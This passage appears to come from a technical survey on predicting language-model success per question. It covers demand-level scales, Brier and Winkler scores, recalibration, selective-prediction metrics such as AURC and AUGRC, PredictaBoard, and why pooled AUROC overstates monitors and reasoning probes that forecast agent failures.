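Like any other assessor, the random forest learns directly from results which combinations of demand levels tend to go with success. It does not use the ability profile, so the high scores in the table are evidence that demand levels are useful features, but not evidence for comparing abilities with demands.

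The supplement to *General Scales* tests the comparison itself. For each of the 18 scales, the researchers subtracted the demand *d* from the ability *a* and applied the logistic function, as in the Rasch model. They then combined the results, together with the chance *u* that a guess succeeds, in a generalised mean:

$$S = \left( \frac{1}{19} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{18} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^r + u^r \right] \right)^{1/r}.$$

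The setting *r* determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. If there are only two scales, and the system's ability is two levels above the demand on one and three below it on the other, the logistic function gives 0.88 and 0.05. With *r* at 1, the formula gives their ordinary average, 0.46. As *r* approaches 0, the result approaches their geometric mean, 0.20, which is more sensible if the system needs both abilities.

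The best AUROC was 0.757, at *r* = 0.25, with a calibration error of 0.106. The geometric mean had an AUROC of only 0.738, possibly because of how the formula treats guessing. If nobody could guess the answer to an open question, its *u* is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero however able the system is.

So a formula that anybody can check by hand ranks instances much better than chance, but clearly worse than the forest, which scores 0.839. Some of the difference is probably because this particular formula weights all 18 demands equally. A user still has to choose between the forest's more accurate prediction and the formula's, which follows directly from the profile.

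### How much depends on the rater

GPT-4o supplied the ratings, and it makes mistakes. For example, it rated a multiple-choice question on the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters rated the question at level 0. But when five people rated a sample of instances and settled on a consensus, GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 generally count as good. Its ratings also changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options.

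GPT-4o was both a rater and a subject model, and it was the most predictable of the 15 subjects. It was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, with an AUROC of 0.876 instead of 0.882. This suggests that GPT-4o's predictability doesn't depend on it rating questions as demanding when it is about to get them wrong, which would make the method a form of self-assessment.

A more serious concern is that the ratings add a large language model's judgement to the prediction, while the other predictors had no access to such judgement. The supplement has results for several variants, shown here as average AUROCs.

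| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers, rated by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All 19, rated by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| All 19, rated by LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Six most important numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, no ratings | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

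When LLaMA-3.1-8B rated the demands, the demand levels predicted success less well than the same model fine-tuned on the text, on both familiar and new tasks. They did better only on new benchmarks, by 0.022. Much of the original advantage on new tasks may therefore come from GPT-4o's better reading of the questions. The advantage on new benchmarks is better evidence for the scales because it remains with the smaller rater, though it is less than half as large as with GPT-4o.

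The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each input from 1 to 5. A forest that used only this rating had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, this crude rating did about as well as 300 hours of fine-tuning. With the 18 rubrics and unguessability, the AUROC was about 0.05 higher on new benchmarks and about 0.11 higher on familiar tasks and new tasks, so the detailed scales do add information.

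Having a large model rate every question also costs money, and 18 ratings per question could use up much of the money saved by not running an expensive model on questions it will fail.

### Demands that rise together

Questions that require a lot of one ability often require a lot of others. For instance, the rating for forming new concepts has correlations above 0.8 with two other ratings. The researchers point out that questions can still be high on one of these scales and low on the other, and that the correlations may reflect the choice of benchmarks. The overlap does little harm to prediction. On new benchmarks, the six most important numbers predict success almost as well as all 19.

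Overlap is a bigger problem for explanation. On average, the forests relied most on the rating of how far a question requires someone to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. If that rating tends to be high on questions that are hard for several reasons, we can learn little from its importance about why the model failed. The order of importance also differs between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important rating for the LLaMA models but was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

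It also weakens the claim that an ability doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. Adding copies of existing level 5 questions leaves the ability unchanged, but replacing them with different ones might change it. A level 5 chemistry question that also needs level 4 mathematics is probably harder than one that needs no mathematics, yet both count towards the same point on the curve for natural sciences. According to the supplement, the method does depend on the correlations in the set of questions.

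### Old models and a scale that stops at five

The newest models in the study are o1 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models, which were current in early 2025. Since o1 already got 84% of the instances right, more recent models would presumably leave few failures to learn from. The ratings also group all questions at level 5 or above together, so a hard exam problem and an unsolved research problem could get the same rating.

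This affects the ability profiles too. The strongest models have some abilities above 5, although no question is rated above 5. These values come from extending the fitted curve, and the researchers fixed its far end by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. That assumed point carries half the weight in the fit, so the estimated ability of a model that still succeeds often at level 5 depends heavily on it. The researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ questions into levels from 5 to 10+, but this would need many more very hard questions than the current set contains.

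### Flexible predictors with plenty of data

A small set of meaningful features leaves out anything the rubrics don't mention, such as whether a question contains a table. A predictor trained on the text can still use that information.

The results for familiar tasks show signs of this. The fine-tuned LLaMA had a higher AUROC for ten of the 15 subject models, though never by more than 0.016, and it had only about 14,500 training instances for each. Flexibility helped even when the 19 demand levels were the only input. A plain logistic regression reached 0.801, compared with the forest's 0.839, because it could not represent combinations of demands.

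A hospital with tens of thousands of graded answers to its own staff's questions might therefore do better with a predictor trained on the text of those questions, after correcting the predictor's probabilities. Demand levels are more attractive when a new department starts using the model and nobody has graded answers to its questions. A fair comparison in that case would include modern embeddings, which the study did not test.

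## How to score the predictions

A single score cannot show both how well a predictor ranks questions and how well calibrated it is. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned LLaMA ranked questions as well as the forest with demand levels did, but its calibration error was about four times as large. The two would be about equally useful to a hospital that only wants a pharmacist to check the riskiest tenth of its questions, but the forest would be better for a hospital that needs to know whether an answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

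Ten questions are enough to show how the main scores differ. The table lists them in order of an assessor's estimates. The last column gives the subject model's accuracy if a user accepts that question and every question above it.

| Question | Estimate | Outcome | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 100% |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 100% |
| 4 | 0.8 | wrong | 75% |
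| 5 | 0.7 | right | 80% |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 83% |
| 7 | 0.4 | wrong | 71% |
| 8 | 0.3 | right | 75% |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1 | wrong | 60% |

Six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. The Brier score is 0.161, compared with 0.24 for an assessor that always predicts the base rate of 0.6.

### Two parts of the Brier score

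A Brier score can be poor because the stated probabilities are wrong, or because the assessor cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. To separate the two, group the questions by the estimate they received. Suppose a group has the estimate *p* and the model gets a share *q* of it right. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for the successes and *p*² for the failures, which averages to

$$p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

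Averaging the first term over all the questions gives the calibration loss. If group *k* contains a share *w* of the questions, this is

$$L_{\text{cal}} = \sum_k w_k (q_k - p_k)^2.$$

Averaging the second term in the same way gives the refinement loss,

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \sum_k w_k\, q_k(1-q_k),$$

and the Brier score is the sum of the two losses.

The model in the drug example gets 90% of questions about adults right and 30% of those about children, and there are twice as many questions about adults. An assessor that gives 80% for every adult question and 50% for every child question has a calibration loss of 0.02 and a refinement loss of 0.13, for a Brier score of 0.15. Changing the two estimates to 90% and 30% would remove the calibration loss but not the refinement loss, because the assessor would still give the same estimate to every question in each group. *Calibeating* (2022) points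 out that the refinement loss is the lowest Brier score anyone can reach by replacing each distinct estimate with another value. To score lower, the assessor has to divide the questions more finely.

A three-term version, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) credits to Murphy (1973), writes the refinement loss as the base-rate score, here 0.21, minus the "resolution", here 0.08. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the average, and higher is better. Some older work used the same word for the refinement loss, for which lower is better, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

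The decomposition needs many questions per group. In the table of ten, nearly every estimate occurs only once, so each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The refinement loss is therefore zero and the calibration loss is 0.161, which would suggest that the assessor separates successes from failures perfectly. In practice, researchers put similar estimates into bins, and the result depends partly on the width of the bins.

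An assessor with zero calibration loss can also be wrong about particular kinds of question. Suppose that, among questions about children, the model gets 10% of dosing questions and 50% of the others right, and the two kinds are equally common. An estimate of 30% for every question matches the observed frequency for the group but is wrong for both kinds. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls this remaining error grouping loss. The extreme case is a constant assessor, which gives the same estimate for every input. Its expected calibration error can still be close to zero, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.

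### Adjusting for the base rate

The base-rate score, *q*(1 − *q*), is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time, 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. A score of 0.09 is therefore very good for the first model, but it only matches the base-rate score for the second.

In the data-wrangling study, predictions about very weak models can have low Brier scores even when they poorly distinguish successes from failures. For one BIG-G model that solved about 5% of the problems, Zhou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.022, far lower than for Davinci, but an AUROC of only 0.636.

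Robert Winkler proposed a correction in 1994, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it in their benchmark for assessors. For an estimate *p*, an outcome *y* (1 or 0) and a base rate *c*, the score is

$$W = \frac{(c-y)^2 - (p-y)^2}{T}, \qquad T = \begin{cases}(1-c)^2 & \text{if } p \ge c\\ c^2 & \text{if } p < c.\end{cases}$$

The numerator is the improvement in squared error over the base rate. The denominator is the largest improvement possible for an estimate on the same side of the base rate. An assessor that always gives the base rate scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the subject model's accuracy. In the table, question 1 scores 0.98. Question 6 scores 0 because its estimate equals the base rate, and question 4, the confident mistake, scores −1.75. The average over all ten questions is 0.305.

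Winkler's score makes results on different subject models easier to compare, but it becomes very sensitive to individual questions when the subject model is strong. With a base rate of 0.9, an estimate of 100% for a question the model gets wrong scores −19, which cancels 19 perfect forecasts of success. A few errors in the answer key could change which of two assessors scores better. We would want a large test set, or at least an uncertainty range, before trusting such a comparison.

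### Correcting the probabilities

If the refinement loss is low and the calibration loss is high, the remedy is recalibration, which means learning a function that converts the assessor's estimates into better-calibrated ones. The two common methods both need graded answers held out from the assessor's training data.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. If *s* is the assessor's raw score, the corrected probability is

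$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

with *a* and *b* chosen to make the graded outcomes as probable as possible. Since there are only two numbers to fit, a fairly small set of graded answers can be enough. The drawback is that the curve can only stretch, squeeze or shift the scores. It cannot repair an assessor that is accurate at both ends of the range but far too optimistic in the middle.

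Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher estimate should never lead to a lower corrected probability. It sorts the questions by estimate and merges neighbours whenever the one with the higher estimate has the lower success rate. At the bottom of the table, the model got questions 10 and 9 wrong, so their corrected probability is 0%. It got question 8 right but got question 7 wrong, which has a higher estimate, so the method merges them and gives both 50%. The model got questions 6 and 5 right and question 4 wrong, so the method merges all three at 67%. The model got the top three right, so they get 100%.

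This lowers the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.117, but most of the improvement comes from fitting and testing the correction on the same ten outcomes. The corrected assessor would assign a probability of 1 to any question with an original estimate of 0.9, based on three successes. Isotonic regression is usually safer with thousands of graded answers because it can fit any rising curve, but with a few dozen, Platt scaling is less likely to fit noise in the sample.

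Neither method can reverse the order of two questions' estimates, as long as *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, which changes the AUROC slightly. A correction learned on one kind of question may be wrong for another. For example, P(IK) estimates were too low on some new tasks and too high on others.

### When to reject a question

A user who has a probability still has to decide what to do with it. The classic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs *E* and rejecting a question costs *R*. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, so the user should accept when

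$$p \ge 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

If acting on a wrong dose is ten times as bad as looking the dose up, the nurse should accept only answers with an estimate of at least 90%. In the table, she accepts the first three and looks up the other seven. With a penalty of 1 for each lookup and 10 for each wrong dose, her total is 7, compared with 10 for looking everything up and 40 for trusting every answer.

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. Halving every estimate in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but the highest estimate would be 0.475 and the nurse would reject everything. If she had a few hundred graded answers, she could instead find a suitable threshold by trying different ones on them, and only the ranking would matter.

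An organisation often can't quantify the harm an error does, but it can say how many errors it will tolerate. At a given threshold, coverage is the share of questions the user accepts, and selective risk is the share of those that the model gets wrong. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of one in six, or 17%.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same trade-off at every threshold by plotting accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) uses it for exam marking, where a teacher must mark every answer the program doesn't.

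The predictably valid region (PVR) is the point on this curve that marks the largest share of questions a user can accept while keeping the error rate within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the share in the table is 60%. (Accuracy dips to 75% after question 4 but recovers to 83%, so a user who stopped at that dip would have accepted only half as many questions.) With a tolerance of 10%, the share falls to 30%. The website for PredictaBoard, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, calls these the 0.8 and 0.9 PVR, after the accuracy required.

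A share measured this way tends to be too high, because the threshold is chosen after seeing the outcomes. Three right answers out of three is also weak evidence of 90% accuracy, since a model with a 70% chance on each question would get three in a row right about a third of the time. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of programs that identify molecules, uses a stricter procedure. An algorithm picks the threshold in advance, given a target error rate and an allowed probability of missing it, and the researchers then check the error rate and coverage on separate data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far the actual error rate is from the target, averaged over a range of targets, which is the kind of test a hospital needs if it has promised its patients a particular error rate.

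### The trouble with averaging over thresholds

Researchers who compare methods often don't know what tolerance future users will have, so they average over all tolerances. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the average accuracy over every possible share of inputs rejected. For the table it is about 0.81, the mean of the last column. Many papers instead report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is about 0.19 here. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the two measures contain the same information, since each is 1 minus the other.

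These areas depend on the subject model's accuracy as well as on the assessor. For a model that gets six out of ten inputs right, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.11, and a random ranking has 0.4 on average. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal to rescale the area relative to these two values, so that results on different models and data sets are easier to compare.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the problem goes deeper than scale. Selective risk is a sensible figure for someone who has already fixed a threshold and wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer. Averaging it over thresholds gives far too much weight to a failure near the top of the ranking, because such a failure is included at every threshold and makes up a large share of the accepted cases when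 there are few of them. With *N* questions, a failure in place *t* adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to the AURC. Moving a failure from first place to second lowers the AURC 500 times as much as moving one from place 500 to place 501.

Their alternative divides the accepted failures by all the questions, including the rejected ones. They call this the generalised risk. Averaging it over coverage gives the AUGRC, for which lower is better and which depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC:

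$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the rate of undetected failures, averaged over thresholds. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that, of two random cases, either both are failures or only one is and it has the higher confidence score. Their formula gives half that probability, but this doesn't affect comparisons between predictors.

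Below are the scores of three assessors for a model that gets six out of ten questions right. The assessors differ only in where they rank the four failures.

| Places of the failures | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Accepted at 20% tolerance | Accepted at 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9, 10 (the example above) | 0.83 | 0.189 | 0.12 | 60% | 30% |
| 3, 8, 9, 10 | 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.12 | 70% | 20% |
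| 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.79 | 0.187 | 0.13 | 60% | 40% |

The third assessor has the worst AUROC and the best AURC. Traub and colleagues consider this a defect, since a score should improve when the ranking improves and the accuracy stays the same. They also found it in real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method was more accurate and better at ranking than another, but the other had the better AURC. This was caused by a handful of the first method's 446 failures, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across 13 measures of confidence and six sets of images, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three measures on five of the sets.

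Their argument is convincing for general comparisons and applies equally to the AUARC. But the table shows why a user might want a score that penalizes confident failures. A hospital with a tolerance of 10% could accept 40% of the questions with the third assessor and only 20% with the second, so choosing between the two by AURC would have given it the better one. The second assessor is better at a tolerance of 20%. An average over thresholds includes many that a particular user would never choose, and Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over a limited range when some thresholds are known to be irrelevant.

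When failure is recorded only as yes or no, none of these areas reflects how bad each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves for the AURC that two systems with errors in the same places in the ranking have the same area, even if one makes trivial mistakes and the other makes serious ones. The generalised risk can use a graded measure of error instead, if someone has graded the errors.

### PredictaBoard

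*PredictaBoard* applies several of these scores to language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors are simple classifiers that use various text embeddings. The researchers trained them on results from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. To test whether the predictions transfer to a different kind of question, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models.

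The benchmark scores each model and its assessor as a pair, because users benefit from the combination and improving either one can improve it. Suppose one model is right 85% of the time and has a useless assessor, while another is right 50% of the time and has a perfect one. If a user tolerates errors in up to 20% of accepted answers, they can accept every answer from the first model and about 60% from the second (the 50% that are right, plus as many wrong ones as the tolerance allows). At a tolerance of 10%, they can accept almost none from the first but still about 55% from the second. Which pair is better therefore depends on the tolerance, and accuracy or AUROC alone isn't enough to predict this.

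When an assessor and a model are scored as a pair, the accepted share can rise because the assessor got better or because the model made fewer mistakes, and the figure doesn't show which. For example, a model that is right 92% of the time meets a 10% error tolerance on the full set with no assessor. The separate AUROC and Brier scores are still needed to see what the assessor contributes.

Most of the assessors did little better than the baseline, and the best AUROC was around 0.7. The share of inputs accepted fell sharply when the required accuracy was 90% or more. Predictions of GPT-3's success on data wrangling were much better, with an AUROC of about 0.92, but the number of worked examples in a prompt probably made many of those failures easy to foresee.

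The sharp fall is what one would expect from an AUROC of 0.7. Consider a model that is right 70% of the time, and suppose the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The accepted shares can then be calculated:

| AUROC | 80% accuracy required | 90% required | 95% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 66% | 49% |

An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 looks useful if one error in five is acceptable, but it would reject almost every question for a nurse who can tolerate only one in twenty. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so the exact share of questions rejected will differ, but an assessor with a respectable AUROC can still be nearly useless at a strict tolerance.

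*PredictaBoard* was released in February 2025 and covers only models from before then. Its 12 assessors are deliberately basic, and none is a probe on activations, although the rules allow one. The results are a baseline for better assessors to beat, and they don't establish how predictable language models are.

### Matching the score to the use

Someone with a fixed tolerance for errors should measure the share of questions accepted at that tolerance, with the acceptance threshold set on separate data. The AUROC and other areas under curves are poor substitutes, as the table of bell curves shows. Someone who can assign a loss to errors should apply Chow's rule to held-out questions and add up the resulting losses. This tests the ranking and the probabilities together, in units that matter to the user.

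A router compares one model's estimate with another's, so the estimates must be well calibrated as well as rank each model's questions correctly. If one assessor always overestimates the chance of success by ten points, the router will send that assessor's model too many questions. The Brier score is a reasonable summary if it appears next to the base-rate score for the same model. Winkler's score is more convenient when the table covers many models of very different strength.

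For research on what makes questions hard, the AUROC is usually enough, since it isn't affected by the base rate or by errors in the probabilities that recalibration could fix. But it can make an assessor look more useful than it is when failures are rare. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 questions wrong, and an assessor flags 80 of those along with 10% of the questions the model gets right. The assessor ranks the questions well, but only 7% of the 1,070 answers it flags are wrong. *STEP* (2026) therefore also reports the area under a precision-recall curve for errors, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Unlike the AUROC, this area falls when failures become rarer, even if the assessor is just as good at ranking, so a comparison between two models with different error rates needs both measures.

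## Whether predictors recognise hard instances or only hard tasks and strong models

Researchers often pool results from several models or benchmarks and report a single AUROC. That figure can be high even if the predictor uses no information about individual instances. Suppose one agent solves eight of ten tasks and another solves four of the same ten. A predictor gives 80% for everything the first agent attempts and 40% for everything the second attempts. The agents have 12 successes and 8 failures, which make 96 pairs of a success and a failure. In 48 of these, the stronger agent succeeded and the weaker one failed, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks 8 pairs wrongly and ties on the other 40. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.71.

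Benchmarks can have the same effect. If a model gets most questions right on one benchmark and most wrong on another, a predictor can score well across both just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. A pooled AUROC alone therefore does not show how much of the score a predictor could achieve by knowing only which models are strong and which benchmarks are hard.

### How much comes from the agents' strength

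Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, work this out for predictors based on item response theory. Since the chance of success there depends on ability θ minus difficulty β, such a predictor ranks runs by that difference. Take a random success, by agent *i* on task *s*, and a random failure, by agent *j* on task *t*. The predictor ranks the success higher if agent *i*'s advantage in ability is larger than the extra predicted difficulty of its task. With a hat for predicted difficulty,

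$$\text{AUROC} = P(\theta_i - \theta_j > \hat\beta_s - \hat\beta_t).$$

If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\theta_i > \theta_j).$$

This is the chance that the successful agent is the stronger of the two, counting ties as half. Stronger agents succeed more often, so the chance is above 0.5 whenever the agents differ in ability.

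To see how large the effect is in practice, they used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. The tasks came from 17 benchmarks in fields such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. They kept the fitted abilities and tried several ways of assigning difficulties to the tasks:

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled among the tasks | 0.610 |
| The same difficulty for every task | 0.715 |
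| The average difficulty of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| The task's own fitted difficulty | 0.937 |

The last row is an upper limit because the fit used the same outcomes it predicts. The shuffled difficulties do worse than a constant difficulty because they add noise to a ranking based on ability. Even so, a predictor with worthless difficulty estimates could reach an AUROC of 0.61, and one that used only the benchmark averages could reach 0.81.

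#### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

To remove both advantages, Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then predicted each task's rescaled difficulty from its description and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and fitted values, which does not use the models' abilities.

Their predictors used the length of the description, embeddings, and the uncertainty of small language models. To measure uncertainty, they had a large model write some reasoning about the task, then recorded how unsure a smaller model was about each next token of that text.

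| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty of one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with five small models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A rank correlation of 0.399 is useful but modest. In a related test where the correlations were slightly higher, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations varied widely across unseen benchmarks, so the predictions were probably close to useless for some of them.

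One proposed use of predictors is to find faulty tasks by looking for those that are much harder or easier than predicted. The two examples given are weak evidence for this. An OpenAI audit had found that one coding task lacked necessary information and that models had probably seen another in training. As one would expect, agents solved the first 9% of the time and the second 72%. But the predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, so the difference between them came entirely from the agents' results.

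#### What this means for earlier results

The criticism is aimed at the use of AUROC in "Agent Psychometrics", the study of coding agents by Ge and colleagues described earlier. However, the study did report the right baseline, each agent's average success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, its combination of ratings and embeddings closed a little over half of the gap between that baseline and the upper limit. Ratings of the problem statement alone closed about 30%. The gains are real but smaller than a comparison with an AUROC of 0.5 would suggest.

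*General Scales* trained a separate assessor for each model, so differences in strength between models cannot raise its AUROCs. However, it pooled instances from 20 benchmarks, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks could still raise them. PredictaBoard scored one model at a time on a single set of exam questions, which removes both effects. This may be part of the reason its best assessors reached only about 0.7.

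### Telling hard tasks from failing runs

A similar problem affects monitors, programs that watch an agent at work and predict whether the current run will fail, so that somebody can stop a bad run early and save the cost of finishing it. Monitors read part of the agent's output, so they are not assessors, but researchers usually score them the same way.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real bug reports from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each bug ten times. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and predict a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the first bug and 10% for every attempt at the second.

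The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy bug and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the success is on the hard bug and the failure is on the easy one, so it ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs compare two attempts at the same bug and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. For either bug alone it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same estimate.

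In general, if a share *w* of the pairs compares runs by the same model on the same task,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

In the example *w* is 0.18, but it is usually lower in a large benchmark, where a random success and a random failure seldom come from the same task. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.93% of the pairs differed in task, model or both. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect ranking on the pairs that shared both, with no change on the others, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

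#### How monitors did on repeated attempts

The largest collection contained 80,036 coding runs by three of Meta's Llama 3 models. The table compares a monitor that reads the beginning of a run with predictors that use no part of the run.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the bug report and name of the project | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
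| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The second row shows the AUROC a predictor can reach from task difficulty alone, but estimating difficulty this way requires other attempts at the same task. For a new task, the simple text predictor in the first row reached an AUROC of only 0.598. A predictor can therefore get a high pooled AUROC without any information about the current run, although this is hard to do from the text alone.

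The monitor became more informative as the runs went on, but not with every agent. In 67,074 runs by a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the monitor's same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66. Probes on the activations of two other models averaged 0.51 on same-task pairs in the early turns. In a separate collection of runs by 17 models, failures were harder to detect in stronger models, with a same-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so strength may not be the cause.

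In that collection, a predictor given only the task's subject and official difficulty tier had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for one given only the model's identity. Model strength contributed much more in the 17-benchmark study, perhaps because its agents dated from 2023 to 2026.

Another flaw in some published results is that the monitor was tested on the first quarter of each run, and nobody knows where that quarter ends until the run is over. One monitor scored 0.630 when tested this way, but 0.566 when tested after a fixed number of turns that gave it a similar amount to read. A predictor that used only the run's final length scored 0.614.

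#### Where to spend computation and when to stop

Knowing which tasks are hard helps people decide which to attempt or which model to use. But to decide whether to stop a run, they need to know whether it is going worse than other attempts at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens and 500 coding tasks, an agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that chose tasks partly by how often another model had solved them, and updated its estimates as it went, solved 162. A policy given the agent's true success rates solved 173.

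Part of this gain came from knowing task costs rather than from predicting success. The better policies were also given each task's average cost across all recorded runs, so they could start with the cheap ones. In another collection, a policy that started with no information about difficulty solved 52.5 tasks on average, compared with 46.1 for one that started with another model's results.

On 250 held-out tasks, a rule that stopped runs early when a monitor predicted failure solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the policy that chose tasks, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to that policy did not improve it. By simulating monitors of different quality, the researchers estimated that early stopping would start to help at a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. The real monitors scored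 between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. The estimated thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget, and nobody has yet tested them on live agents.

### The same problem in reasoning traces

Several groups have reported that a probe can predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether the final answer will be right. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that these results need a question-only baseline, which is a predictor given the problem but none of the reasoning. Most of the studies had only one attempt per problem, so their AUROCs compared only attempts at different problems.

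Bulut predicted whether each attempt at a problem would succeed from the success rate of the other attempts, a rough measure of the problem's difficulty. Most problems had only one other attempt. The method used neither the text of the problem nor the reasoning. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, it had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes had reported.

Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes using public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 when it read only the first four tokens, close to the published result. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, its AUROC averaged 0.496, which is about chance. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the earliest activations mostly carried over information from the prompt.

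Early reasoning may still contain some information about the attempt. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem worked well on three problems where failures were rare. On two of these, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, so the probes were probably detecting that the model had skipped most of its reasoning.

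Kirin provides a stronger counterexample. On the earlier pairs of right and wrong answers, the probe picked the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. But a simple word-frequency model given the same tokens reached 75%. Across different questions, adding activations to the token probabilities and question features raised the AUROC by about 0.05, a gain that Kirin describes as unresolved.

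Bulut also ran a test on two small models, with rules fixed in advance. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, a few counts from its text and the identity of the model. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The uncertainty range for the change was −0.05 to +0.17, so this test cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

### Why predicting difficulty may be enough

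The criticism of monitors does not apply to assessors. An assessor makes its estimate before the model starts, so it gives every attempt at an instance the same estimate, and its same-task AUROC is always 0.5, however good it is. In the Django example, no predictor could reach an AUROC above 0.90 from the bug reports alone. A nurse deciding whether to trust a model on a dosing question wants to know how often the model gets such a question right, so an assessor only needs to identify which questions are hard.

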